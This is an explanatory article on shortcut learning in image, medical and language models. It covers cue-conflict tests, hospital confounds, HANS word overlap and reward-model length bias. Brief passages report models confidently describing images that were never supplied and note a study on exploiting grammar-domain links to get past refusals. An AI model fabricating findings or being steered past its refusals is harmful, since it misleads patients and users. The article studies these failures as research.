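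### Four tests on a network with known weights

The cow and camel network from the first section is useful for comparing tests because we know its rule. After one training step, its weights were 0.40 for shape and 0.45 for background. It scored 95%, and its answer matched the background in every picture.

A removal test takes a feature away and measures the fall in accuracy. The size of the fall depends on what the network can do without the feature, as well as on how much it normally relies on it. Suppose a network scores 95% on a set of pictures, and the background decides every answer. If a tester greys out every background, so that this input is 0, accuracy falls only five points, to 90%, because the network can still use shape. If the tester instead swaps backgrounds among the pictures at random, accuracy falls to 50%.

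Removing a feature can also make an image unlike anything in the training set, such as a cow on plain grey, and a network might fail on it for that reason alone. A good control is an equally strange change that leaves the suspected feature in place. The questioner who didn't know the answer served this purpose in the tests of Hans.

A cue-conflict test makes two features point to different labels and records which one determines the network's answer. On cow shapes against sand, this network answers "camel" every time, but the result depends on the strength of each cue. If the sand entered at half strength (-0.5 instead of -1), the score would be 0.40 - 0.225 = 0.175, which is positive, so the network would answer "cow". The test therefore shows which cue determines the answer in the tester's pictures, but not how much each cue contributes on ordinary pictures, where the cues usually agree.

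A within-group test holds the proxy constant, for example by scoring the network only on pictures with grass. Plain accuracy is misleading here, since 95% of the animals on grass are cows and a network that always answered "cow" would score 95%. Medical studies usually report the AUROC instead, which is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. For the cow and camel data, the values are:

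| Rule | AUROC, all pictures | AUROC, grass only |
|---|---|---|
| Background only | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Shape only | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| The network, which weighs both | 0.99 | 0.90 |

The network's AUROC falls by 0.09 to 0.90 within groups, where the background can't help, and it reaches that 0.90 by using shape. The within-group test therefore shows that the network has learned about shape, which isn't apparent from its yes-or-no answers. But the test requires a record of the proxy for every example, and a fall in AUROC can also mean that the cases in one group are harder.

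Testing at a new site, such as another hospital, is the only one of the four tests that can detect a proxy nobody has thought of, since it doesn't require naming the proxy in advance. Its results are the hardest to interpret, because many things differ between two hospitals. A network that relies on a proxy can still pass if the proxy is also correlated with the label at the new site.

### Why heat maps are weaker evidence

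Many studies instead use heat maps, which colour each pixel by its estimated influence on the network's output. The method that highlighted roadside bushes for NVIDIA's steering network produces this kind of map.

A heat map shows where the influential pixels are, but not which property of them matters. If the pixels on a cow light up, the network might be using the animal's outline, the texture of its hide or its brown colour. Similarly, a record of where Hans was looking would have pointed to the questioner, but it would not have shown whether he was working out the answer or reading the questioner's cues.

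A heat map can give false reassurance, as a COVID-19 study shows. In *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, Bassi and Attux trained a network to classify chest X-rays as COVID-19, pneumonia or normal. Their heat maps highlighted areas of the lungs that radiologists had also marked as potentially important for COVID-19. But their results differed between internal and external data, and they concluded that the data set was biased.

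One possible reason is that some proxies are spread over the whole image. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks, called detectives, that each detect one kind of shortcut, such as image sharpness or contrast. If a detective can separate COVID-positive X-rays from negative ones better than chance, the property it detects correlates with the label. The detectives detected sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an open collection made by computer scientists, but not in three collections that medical professionals had curated. A network that relied on sharpness could produce a heat map centred on the lungs, because the lung area of an X-ray also has some degree of sharpness.

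Heat maps are still useful for suggesting which features a network may rely on. If one highlights a printed letter in the corner of an X-ray, a researcher can cover the letter and see whether the network's answer changes.

### Texture against shape

The best-known cue-conflict experiment, reported in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018), tested whether convolutional networks recognise objects in photographs by their shape, as most researchers then assumed, or by their texture. In an initial test with texture removed from the images, people recognised black silhouettes and edge drawings much better than the networks did. But a network trained on photographs has never seen a line drawing, so it might have failed because the drawings were unfamiliar rather than because they lacked texture.

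They therefore made 1,280 images that kept a more natural look but contained conflicting cues. An algorithm called style transfer redrew one object with the surface of another, which produced the cat with elephant skin mentioned earlier. People and networks sorted the images into 16 categories. The team counted only answers that matched either the shape or the texture, and calculated the share that matched the shape:

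| | Answers that followed shape |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

They also tested whether the preference came from the network's design or its training data. They repainted the ImageNet photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the category. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images followed shape in 81% of its counted answers. The design was the same, so the original preference depended heavily on the data. Texture was useful for classifying the ordinary ImageNet photographs. A modified network that could only combine evidence from patches 9 pixels wide put the right category among its top five guesses 70% of the time on ordinary ImageNet, compared with 10% when trained and tested on the repainted images.

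Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the conclusion. They raise three objections to the conflict images and the way people responded to them:

- The "texture" often included colour and pieces of outline, so a network that followed it might have been using something else.
- Style transfer spread the texture over the background as well as the object, which gave it more of the image than the shape had.
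- People answered by clicking on icons that showed silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape.

The second objection is the half-strength sand in reverse. A cue that fills the whole picture can win because there is more of it.

Burgert and colleagues used removal instead. They took 800 photographs from 16 categories and weakened one kind of feature at a time. Cutting an image into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffling the pieces disrupted its overall shape, and a 6-by-6 grid disrupted local shape, such as the outline of an ear. A filter that smooths surfaces but keeps edges weakened texture, and conversion to greyscale removed colour. Twenty people saw the images for a fifth of a second each and chose from a list of category names, without icons. The table shows how much of their original accuracy people and networks kept:

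| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| MobileNetV3 | 80% | 22% | 76% | 86% |

A ResNet-50 with basic training lost far more performance when local shape was disrupted than when texture was removed. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks have no built-in texture bias and mainly rely on local shape. With a modern training recipe, the same architecture retained more than twice as much performance when local shape was disrupted.

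The two changes to the images were not equally strong, however. The team measured their effects on ImageNet photographs and found that the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture, while shuffling on the finer grid left only about 18% of the shape. Some of the gap between 80% and 28% may therefore arise because shuffling removed more of the shape than smoothing removed of the texture. But people kept 76% of their accuracy on the same shuffled images, so the images still contained enough information to recognise most objects, and the basic ResNet-50 failed to use it.

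Shuffling can also break up patterns that some people would call texture. A 6-by-6 grid cuts a standard 224-pixel image into tiles about 37 pixels wide. Only about 2% of the possible square windows 33 pixels wide fit inside a single tile without crossing a seam, compared with about 60% of windows 9 pixels wide. The finding is therefore evidence against the view that the network relies only on very fine surface detail, but weaker evidence about whether it relies on patterns the size of an eye or a bottle cap.

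Much of the disagreement is over how to define texture. Geirhos and colleagues explicitly allow a texture to contain small shapes, and one of their textures is an image of many bottles side by side. Burgert and colleagues would count each bottle's outline as local shape. On either definition, the older networks depend more than people do on information within small regions of the image.

The two experiments also measure different things, and both results can be true of the same network. In the cow and camel example, the network follows the background whenever the features conflict, yet greying out the background lowers accuracy by only five points. Similarly, a ResNet-50 could follow elephant skin over a cat's outline when the two disagree, but still recognise most cats when their fur is smoothed. The conflict result is more relevant to counterexamples, where the features disagree, and the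 removal result to blurred or faded images, where one of them is missing.

Burgert and colleagues also ran their tests in other fields, using the same ResNet-50 design. Smoothing out texture lowered performance much more in networks trained on satellite and aerial images than in those trained on everyday photographs. Most networks trained on medical images depended strongly on colour. Since the design was the same, these differences must come from the data and the task. Neither dependence is necessarily a fault, because farmland has a characteristic texture and colour helps doctors diagnose skin lesions.

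### Chest X-rays and the hospitals they came from

In medicine, the suspected proxy is often the place where the image was taken. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from three US institutions. They tested networks on new images from the hospitals that had supplied the training data and on images from other hospitals. In three of five comparisons, the networks did significantly worse at the outside hospital.

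The team also found that a network could identify almost perfectly which hospital system an X-ray came from. About a third of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from the National Institutes of Health, so a rule that predicted pneumonia from the hospital system alone would have an AUROC of about 0.86 on the two collections combined.

A network can be able to identify the hospital without using it to detect pneumonia. To test whether pneumonia detectors do use it, Zech and colleagues built several training sets that differed only in how unequal the pneumonia rates at the two hospitals were. When the rates were very unequal, networks scored better on new images from those two hospitals, but not on images from the third. This pattern is hard to explain unless the networks used the hospital as a proxy. It is stronger evidence than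 the falls in accuracy at outside hospitals, because the researchers changed the suspected cause directly.

COVID-19 detection had a more extreme version of the same problem. Researchers who wanted to detect the disease quickly often took positive X-rays from one collection and negative ones from another, so any difference between the collections predicted the label. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, call this a "nearly ideal scenario" for learning shortcuts. They examined recent COVID-19 detectors with several methods for explaining a network's output, including networks that generate altered versions of an image. The detectors relied on confounding factors instead of signs of disease, and they looked accurate in the original tests but failed at new hospitals.

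DeGrave and colleagues warn that testing a network on outside data isn't enough to rule out shortcuts, because some shortcuts may work there too. For example, if two hospitals use portable machines for their sickest patients, a network that recognises images from portable machines will do well at both.

*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* cites a systematic review that found a lack of clinically viable X-ray and scan models a year into the pandemic. It names shortcut learning as one major reason and lists patient positioning and text printed on the image as typical proxies.

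### Other causes of a fall in accuracy

A fall in performance at a new hospital proves that something the network relies on has changed. A broken link between proxy and label is only one possible cause. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction of Molecular Alterations in Colorectal Cancer*, a review of networks that analyse tissue slides, lists many others. Laboratories stain and cut tissue differently, and they use different scanners, magnifications and image compression. The patients may also differ, or have a different mix of mild and severe disease.

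The labels can also differ between hospitals, which may determine the same property of a tumour by staining for proteins, copying stretches of DNA or sequencing. When these methods disagree, as they sometimes do, a network that has learned one hospital's standard will score lower at another, even if it makes no new mistakes about the tissue.

Looking at which cases a network gets wrong helps to distinguish reliance on a proxy from poor image quality. Suppose a cow detector's accuracy falls from 95% to 50% on a new farm, where half the animals stand on a background that usually goes with the other label. If the network relies entirely on background, it gets all of those animals wrong and all the others right. If the farm's camera is so poor that the network is guessing, it gets about half of each group right. Poor images also tend to push AUROC towards 0.5, whereas a proxy whose link with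 the label has reversed can push it below 0.5.

A difficult background could also make animals harder to see, so this check isn't decisive. The most convincing evidence comes from changing only the proxy, either in the test images or, as Zech and colleagues did, in the training set.

### Tumour slides and correlated biomarkers

Proxies in pathology are harder to recognise than a letter in the corner of an X-ray, because many of them are real properties of the tumour. Pathologists use a microscope to examine thin slices of tumour stained with two common dyes. Doctors choosing a treatment often also need a separate laboratory test for biomarkers, such as mutations in particular genes. Several groups have trained networks to predict biomarkers directly from the stained slides.

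Dawood and colleagues tested networks that predict molecular biomarkers from tissue images in a 2026 study in *Nature Biomedical Engineering*, "Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images". They analysed more than 8,000 patient samples from breast, colorectal, lung and endometrial cancers, according to the University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology*.

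One of the study's examples is BRAF, a gene whose mutations can drive cancer. In colorectal cancer, these mutations often occur together with microsatellite instability (MSI), a build-up of errors in short, repeated stretches of DNA. A network trained to predict BRAF mutations can therefore do well by recognising the appearance of tumours with MSI. According to The Pathologist's *Are AI models cheating in biomarker predictions*, the study compares such confounded models with an "ideal" one that uses only the target biomarker's own effects on the tissue.

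Nature Biomedical Engineering's *Peer Review File* for the study explains that high MSI predicts a good response to drugs that release the immune system's brakes, while doctors treat a common BRAF mutation with drugs that block BRAF and related signals. A network that confuses the two could lead a doctor to choose the wrong drug, even if its overall score is high.

Dawood and colleagues mainly used a within-group test. They measured which biomarkers tend to occur together in each collection of patients and trained standard networks to predict biomarkers. They then measured the networks' accuracy separately among patients who shared a second biomarker, a tumour grade (a pathologist's rating of how abnormal the tumour looks) or a level of overall mutation. Accuracy fell substantially in many of these groups, including when the networks predicted BRAF within groups defined by MSI.

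The review file gives AUROCs for predicting mutations in another gene, TP53, in endometrial cancer. Both models in the table use features from TITAN, a large network that others had already trained on pathology slides and reports. One model predicts a single biomarker and the other predicts several at once. They learned from one collection of patients, called TCGA, and the team then tested them on a second, called CPTAC:

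| | TCGA, all grades | TCGA, high grade | CPTAC, all grades | CPTAC, high grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One biomarker | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Several biomarkers | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.60 |

Restricting the test to high-grade tumours lowers the AUROC by 0.06 to 0.14, as expected if the models relied partly on signs of grade. But moving to the second collection lowers it more, even among high-grade tumours, from 0.77 to 0.53 and 0.60.

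Dawood and colleagues attribute the poor results on CPTAC to a change in the association between grade and TP53 mutations. In an older type of model, the AUROC among high-grade tumours dropped from 0.70 on TCGA to 0.36 on CPTAC, and they suggest that this is because TP53 mutations are more frequent in high-grade tumours in TCGA but less frequent in CPTAC. This can't fully explain the drop, because the tumours in this group all have the same recorded grade, and the AUROC compares tumours with and without the mutation, so it doesn't depend on how common the mutation is in the group. Tumours with the same recorded grade may still differ in how abnormal they look, or the model may rely on some other property whose association with TP53 mutations reversed. Differences in staining might contribute, but they would be more likely to pull the AUROC towards 0.5 than down to 0.36. A small group could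 also produce a low value by chance.

One reviewer suggested that differences between patient populations, rather than biological links between biomarkers, might explain the results. The authors agreed that such links needn't be the same everywhere and said this was their point, since networks trained in the usual way learn whichever links hold in their training data. They had also reported results for each collection separately. Another reviewer asked whether the problem was specific to the chosen models. In response, the authors added the TITAN models and found the same pattern of falls within groups.

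In the study's simplest comparison, which needs no stratification, the networks had accuracy scores of just over 80% for some biomarkers, while tumour grade alone gave about 75%. Pathologists already record the grade, so the network adds only about five points to what a doctor could predict without it. This doesn't prove that the network uses grade, since it could reach the same score in another way, but it shows that little of the score requires information about the biomarker's own effects.

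The paper also found that scores on outside data can rise as well as fall when the link between a biomarker and grade differs between collections. An improved score at a second hospital may therefore mean only that the proxy works better there. The paper still suggests using the technology to screen patients for further testing, with a laboratory test to confirm the result.

### Auditing a data set before training

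All these tests require a trained network, and most require someone to suspect a particular feature. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to look for suspect features in the data first. The method, G-AUDIT, comes from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration, and appeared in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2026. For each recorded attribute of the examples, such as the patient's age or the hospital, it measures two things.

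Utility is how much the attribute reveals about the label. The formula is the mutual information between attribute A and label Y,

MI(A; Y) = H(Y) - H(Y | A)

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label and H(Y | A) is the uncertainty that remains once A is known. The team adjusts the result for chance, and a value of 1 means that the attribute determines the label.

Detectability is how well a network can predict the attribute from the input alone. A hospital's name may predict a disease perfectly, but a network can't rely on it if nothing in the image reveals the hospital. To measure detectability, the team trains a separate network to predict the attribute and always tests it on examples left out of its training.

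A disease that affects the image can make the hospital look detectable even if the hospital left no trace of its own. If most patients at one hospital have pneumonia, for example, a network could guess the hospital by recognising pneumonia. Drenkow and colleagues therefore train a separate attribute predictor for each diagnosis, so that the diagnosis can't help predict the attribute. They don't split the data this way when the inputs cause the outcome, as when injuries and illnesses lead to death. Among patients who died, those without serious injuries are more likely to have been ill, so splitting by outcome would create a link between injury and illness that doesn't exist among patients in general.

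The two measures resemble predictivity and availability from the previous section. But detectability is measured with a network trained to find the attribute, so it doesn't show whether a network trained to make the diagnosis would learn that attribute sooner than the signs of disease.

The team applied the method to a public collection of 25,331 photographs of skin lesions, with malignant or benign as the label:

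| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The top three attributes describe the photograph rather than the patient, and probably stand in for the type of camera or the clinic. The team had resized every image to the same dimensions before the audit, but a network could still predict the original height. An audit limited to age, sex and skin colour would have missed all three attributes.

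For a yes-or-no attribute and a balanced label, a utility of 0.05 means that the attribute agrees with the label about 63% of the time. To find out how much harm such a weak link could do, Drenkow and colleagues added an artificial mark to the images, made it agree with the label to varying degrees in training, and then completely reversed the relationship in the test. When the mark's utility matched that of the real attributes, the AUROC fell by about 0.2. This is an approximate worst case, because the mark was fully visible and real links rarely reverse completely.

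G-AUDIT also works on text and tables. In the records of 34,386 intensive-care patients, some of the most detectable attributes were missing measurements, such as an unrecorded temperature. Whether staff take a measurement can depend on how ill they think the patient is, so a missing value may help predict death in a way that changes with hospital routine.

A high rank doesn't prove that a network will use an attribute, or that using it would be wrong. A real sign of cancer would also have high utility and detectability, and Drenkow and colleagues say that someone who knows the field has to judge which attributes are legitimate. There is some evidence that the ranking predicts which attributes networks use. *Data AUDIT* (2023), which introduced an earlier version of the method, reports from results on hundreds of trained models that the method reliably identified nearly invisible artefacts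 that biased networks.

The audit can rank only attributes that someone has recorded. The surgical ink that caused errors in the skin-cancer network described earlier would appear in the table only if someone had noted which photographs contained it.

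## Whether pre-training and scale remove proxies

Most of the networks discussed so far learned from one fairly narrow set of labelled examples. Developers now usually pre-train a network first on a very large and varied collection of data, for example by training it to predict the next word of web pages or match photographs to their captions. They then adapt it to a task by fine-tuning (further training on a smaller labelled set) or prompting (describing the task in the input without changing the weights).

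There is a good argument that this should weaken proxies. Billions of web photographs include plenty of cows on beaches, which are counterexamples that a small set lacks. Pre-training can also make intended features more available. A network that already recognises cow shapes can use them from the first step of fine-tuning, so grass no longer has the advantage of being learned earlier. D'Amour and colleagues' comparison of image networks fits this argument, since the larger, pre-trained BiT performed much better on pixelated photographs than ResNet-50 did.

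Broad pre-training data also contains misleading regularities, and fine-tuning on a small set can make the model rely on proxies again. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes how a fine-tuning set has incidental properties that come from how it was collected. The tuned model can then reproduce those properties even on inputs unlike any in the set.

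Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show this with simple arithmetic in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, on 200 examples, each with two numbers and an answer. The first number was always 2 below the answer and the second always 2 above it, so "add 2 to the first" and "subtract 2 from the second" both fitted every example. On new pairs where the rules disagree, such as 17 and 5, the model followed the first rule 65.3% of the time and the second 34.7%. These figures add up to 100%, as they did for the clients who wanted a cow detector and a pasture detector. Knowing arithmetic didn't help the model work out which number the researchers cared about.

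### The word-overlap test

The best-known test of whether a pre-trained language model relies on proxies is HANS, which D'Amour and colleagues later used to compare their 100 networks. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) built it for *Right for the Wrong Reasons* to study how BERT and three older kinds of network judge whether one sentence implies another. All four had been trained on MNLI, a collection of 392,702 labelled sentence pairs.

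Among MNLI training pairs in which one sentence contains all of the other's words, McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 in which it implies the other and 261 in which it doesn't. They generated 30,000 new pairs from templates, and in half of them word overlap suggests the wrong answer. For example, "The judge called the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer called the judge", although the words are the same.

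BERT scored about 84% on ordinary MNLI sentence pairs. On the pairs in the HANS test set where word overlap points to the wrong answer, it scored far below the 50% expected from guessing. BERT got every pair wrong when the second sentence swapped the subject and object of the first. Crowd workers also found HANS hard, averaging 76%, but they did about equally well whether overlap pointed to the right answer (75%) or the wrong one (77%).

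BERT failed on HANS even though pre-training had probably already supplied the intended feature. An earlier study found that BERT was good at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects. BERT also did very well on HANS after McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 similar pairs to its training data. It could learn the right rule, but ordinary MNLI training did little to favor that rule.

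Counterexamples to the word-overlap proxy were rare in MNLI. There were 261, and in 133 of them only the first sentence contains a negation, as when "I don't care" precedes "I care". A network can get these 133 right by learning that such a negation signals a contradiction, and keep using word overlap everywhere else.

More recent results show improvement, but the proxy hasn't gone away. In *UNMASK* (2026), a rerun of BERT scored 9.5% on the misleading word-overlap pairs, with a spread of 9.8 points. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned two much larger models on a small part of MNLI:

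| | Ordinary MNLI test | HANS, overlap gives the right answer | HANS, overlap misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (*UNMASK*) | 84.6% | not listed | 9.5% (word-overlap pairs only) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.0% | 99.9% | 39.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 92.8% | 99.2% | 45.1% |

The two larger models still scored below chance when overlap pointed to the wrong answer, but made almost no mistakes when it didn't. This is hard to explain unless they relied on overlap or something closely related to it. It's less clear whether fine-tuning introduced the proxy or failed to remove one that was already there. Finding out would require comparing them with the same models before fine-tuning.

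Prompting avoids the small labelled set, but it doesn't guarantee a good result. In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026), Gemma 3 1B IT, a small model with about a billion weights, scored 52.3% on HANS after seeing a few worked examples in its prompt. Always answering "implies" would score 50%, as would guessing, so it's unclear from this score whether the model relied on word overlap or couldn't do the task.

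### What current models can do with leftover cues

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested eight language models, including several released in 2026, by prompting alone. They deleted every noun from pairs of sentences, which often makes it difficult or impossible for people to tell whether one implies the other. They then measured how much of each model's accuracy survived, after subtracting what guessing would earn:

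R = 100 × (score after deletion - chance) / (original score - chance)

With three possible labels, chance is 33.3%, so a model that falls from 90% to 70% keeps about 65% of its performance.

The seven models that answered directly kept 36% to 70% on MNLI. On ANLI, they kept only 14% to 29%. The people who wrote ANLI's sentences were trying to fool strong models, which left fewer cues. The models might also have seen MNLI during pre-training and recognised the damaged sentences. To rule this out, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis made new pairs based on Wikipedia text from after 1 September 2026. Some followed MNLI's writing instructions, and others avoided its best-known cues, such as a negation in sentences that contradict. The table shows R for six of the models:

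| | No nouns, MNLI style | No nouns, cue-free | Only nouns and verbs, MNLI style | Only nouns and verbs, cue-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 72 | 47 | 49 | 71 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 75 | 57 | 50 | 62 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 73 | 54 | 59 | 74 |
| GPT-4o | 60 | 51 | 56 | 69 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53 | 49 | 46 | 70 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50 | 42 | not tested | not tested |

When nouns were removed, all eight models kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style pairs. The order reversed in every model tested when only nouns and verbs were kept, which deletes words such as "not" and "never". Memorisation can't explain either result, because no model had seen the pairs. Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers, had kept about as much of its performance on ANLI as on MNLI, yet it also did better on the new pairs that contained cues.

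On the intact cue-free pairs, the models scored 93% to 98%, at most 5 points lower than on the MNLI-style pairs, so they can evidently draw the inference without the cues. They can also use the cues when little else is left, but these results don't show that they depend on them when given whole sentences. A stricter test would use pairs in which the cue and the meaning point to different answers, as HANS does for word overlap. The new pairs also have weaknesses, since two language models wrote most of them, usually only one volunteer checked each pair, and the cue-free sentences were longer.

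Grammar can also become a proxy. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) finds that language models rely on links between sentence structure and subject area, and that people can exploit these links to get past a model's refusals. The results for GPT-4o and Llama-4 are speculative, because the researchers couldn't confirm that these models were trained on the instruction dataset FlanV2.

### Traces of the camera in image encoders

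Pre-trained image networks can pick up proxies that people are unlikely to look for. An image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, which other systems use for tasks such as classification and search. Earlier research found that these numbers carry information about the camera and how software compressed or resized the file. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) investigated why.

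Photographers may tend to use different camera settings for different subjects. In LAION, a huge collection of captioned web images, football pictures tend to be taken with longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. An encoder that learns to match pictures with captions can therefore do better by detecting the faint pixel patterns that a camera leaves behind.

To test this, they assigned one of 22 compression settings to each ImageNet category and recompressed the training photographs. In different versions of the data, between 0% and 100% of the photographs received their category's setting, and the rest received a random one. They trained a ResNet-50 on each version. The stronger the link between category and setting, the more clearly the network's output revealed the compression setting. Strong links also made the network worse at recognising objects in ordinary test photographs,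 although its accuracy rose on test photographs that had the same link.

Networks trained with a strong link between compression and the categories also revealed more about resizing and camera make, although nobody had tied these to the categories. This suggests that the training made fine pixel traces in general more prominent, not just those left by compression.

Stojnić and colleagues measured how compression affects classification by labelling each test picture according to the most similar pictures in a labelled set. They compared accuracy when only pictures from the correct category shared the test picture's compression with accuracy when only pictures from wrong categories did. The pictures depict the same things in both conditions, so the difference in accuracy shows how much the compression affects the answer.

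For networks trained on artificially generated pictures of ImageNet categories, the difference was 2.0 percentage points for compression and 6.1 for resizing, which the researchers describe as comparable to the values from ordinary ImageNet training. The effect on a normal classifier is therefore modest, at least in this test. Any such effect from generated pictures is surprising, because no camera took them and the team had compressed them all in the same way. The image generator may have reproduced traces from its own training data.

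A second experiment used real camera settings. It trained a new encoder on each of three sets of 6.4 million captioned images from LAION, in which the link between the topic and the settings was strong, natural or weak. The encoder trained on the strong link gave answers that depended most on the camera, and it was the worst at recognising objects. The one trained on the weak link recognised objects best.

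Encoders that learn without labels or captions, such as the DINO family, were less sensitive to these traces. The team attributes this to the lack of labels or captions, but DINOv2's training also blurs and recolours its images, which reduced sensitivity in other networks. However, networks trained with strong compression links were better at telling generated images from real ones, so the pixel traces would count as an intended feature for that task.

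### Answers without images

Multimodal models accept images as well as text. They usually build on a pre-trained language model, so they are very good at predicting answers from words before they learn anything about pictures. In *MIRAGE*, a Stanford preprint, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) sent these models questions such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" with no image attached.

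Live Science's *AI 'mirages' mean tools used to analyze medical scans could fabricate their findings* reports on a test of 12 models. On average, the models confidently described a missing image more than 60% of the time. A common instruction to rely on the visual evidence raised the rate to between 90% and 100% for most of them. Gemini-3-Pro claimed to count exactly 98 people in a nonexistent photograph of a crowd. In medicine, its invented images tended to show disease, so a failed upload could lead to a false diagnosis instead of an error message.

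Asadi and colleagues also tested four leading models on six standard benchmarks without the pictures or videos. The models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy on average.

Some of these results are mainly evidence about the benchmark questions. In the clearest case, the team fine-tuned a text-only version of Qwen 2.5, with 3 billion weights, on 100,000 questions and answers about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On held-out questions from the same benchmark, it beat every multimodal model in the comparison. It also did more than 10% better on average than radiologists, who hadn't practised on the training questions. Because the model had only text to use, the wording of the questions and answer options must predict the answers.

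The 70% to 80% figure is less informative because it includes correct answers that a model could get by guessing. On yes-or-no questions, a model that scores 80% with images would keep 62.5% of that score by guessing at random without them. In MedXpertQA-MM, a medical benchmark with five answer options, GPT-5.1 answered 43.9% of questions correctly without images and 65.5% with them. It kept 67% of its accuracy by the team's measure, but 52% after subtracting the 20% expected from guessing from both scores.

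The benchmark scores also show that the models do use images. Gemini-3-Pro scored 37.9% on MedXpertQA-MM without images and 77.8% with them. This gain of 39.9 points conflicts with the preprint's claim that, in every case tested, accuracy without images was higher than the gain from adding them. The figures may come from separate runs, but the claim seems too strong.

The missing-image test by Asadi and colleagues shows that models often fail to detect that an image is absent, and that a detailed visual description isn't evidence that a model was given one. Asadi and colleagues say they don't claim that models never use images.

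To compare models on questions that need the image, the team removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without it. This left about a quarter of each of three benchmarks. Some of the removals were due to chance, since three models guessing independently among five options would eliminate about 49% of the questions even if the text contained no clues.

The questions left after filtering work somewhat like a cue-conflict test, because each model's answer from text alone was wrong. With the images, the models scored 67% to 73% on the remaining questions from MMMU-Pro, a university-level benchmark. On those from the microscopy benchmark MicroVQA, they scored only 15% to 23%, about what guessing among five options would give. These low scores don't prove that the models ignored the images, because the remaining microscopy questions may simply be harder.

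Training may do little to make vision-language models use images when the text is informative. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) points out that if the question alone predicts the answer almost as well as the question and image together, a model that ignores the image can have nearly the lowest possible training loss. Training data also never include examples with missing or mismatched images, so more data from the same source can't distinguish a model that uses the image from one that doesn't.

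### Reward models

Proxies can also affect the training signal itself. After pre-training, developers often use a second network, called a reward model, to score a language model's answers, and they train the language model to get higher scores. The reward model is a supervised classifier. People compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one, and the network learns to give that answer the higher score. For a prompt x, a chosen answer a and a rejected answer b, the standard loss is

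log(1 + exp(-(R(x, a) - R(x, b))))

This is the logistic loss from the first section, with the difference between the two scores as the margin. The model can lower the loss by scoring answers on any feature that tends to distinguish chosen answers from rejected ones, including length, headings and agreement with the user. Any part of the score that depends only on the prompt cancels out in the difference, so a proxy must involve some property of the answers.

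Even a weak preference for longer answers can lead a reward model to score a wrong answer above a correct one. Suppose people choose a correct answer over an equally long wrong one 80% of the time. Between two equally correct answers, they choose the one that is 100 words longer 60% of the time. A reward model that adds the two effects fits these rates by giving correctness log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 points and every 100 words log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 points. A wrong answer then scores higher than a correct one if it is about 350 words longer.

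The human comparisons might include few pairs with such a large difference in length, so the loss would do little to correct the mistake. But training a language model to raise its score encourages such answers, so the reward model can end up scoring answers unlike those it was trained on.

The right fix depends on why people chose the longer answers. If those answers usually contained more useful information, length is a proxy feature, and adding comparisons with padded answers would provide counterexamples. If people in a hurry chose whatever looked more thorough, the labels are only a stand-in for quality, as health cost was for health need. Labels can also favor agreement over quality, because people may prefer an answer that confirms a false belief.

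Gao and colleagues show how a suggestion can become a proxy, although they used an ordinary classifier instead of a reward model. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to choose among five diagnoses for invented patients. Some training descriptions included an early suggestion that added no medical evidence but matched the correct diagnosis in 70% of those cases. On new cases, the model scored 65.8% without a suggestion and 37.0% when the same cases included a misleading one.

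Some of that fall may have come from a tendency the model had before fine-tuning, but the training data did reward following the suggestion. Training would similarly push a reward model to favour agreement if the user's stated opinion were right in most of its training comparisons.

### What scale has changed

Models have improved on shifted tests. On HANS, BERT got nearly all of the misleading word-overlap pairs wrong, while the two larger models got a little over half of all the misleading pairs wrong. But the larger models also differ from BERT in their pre-training data and fine-tuning, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of scale.

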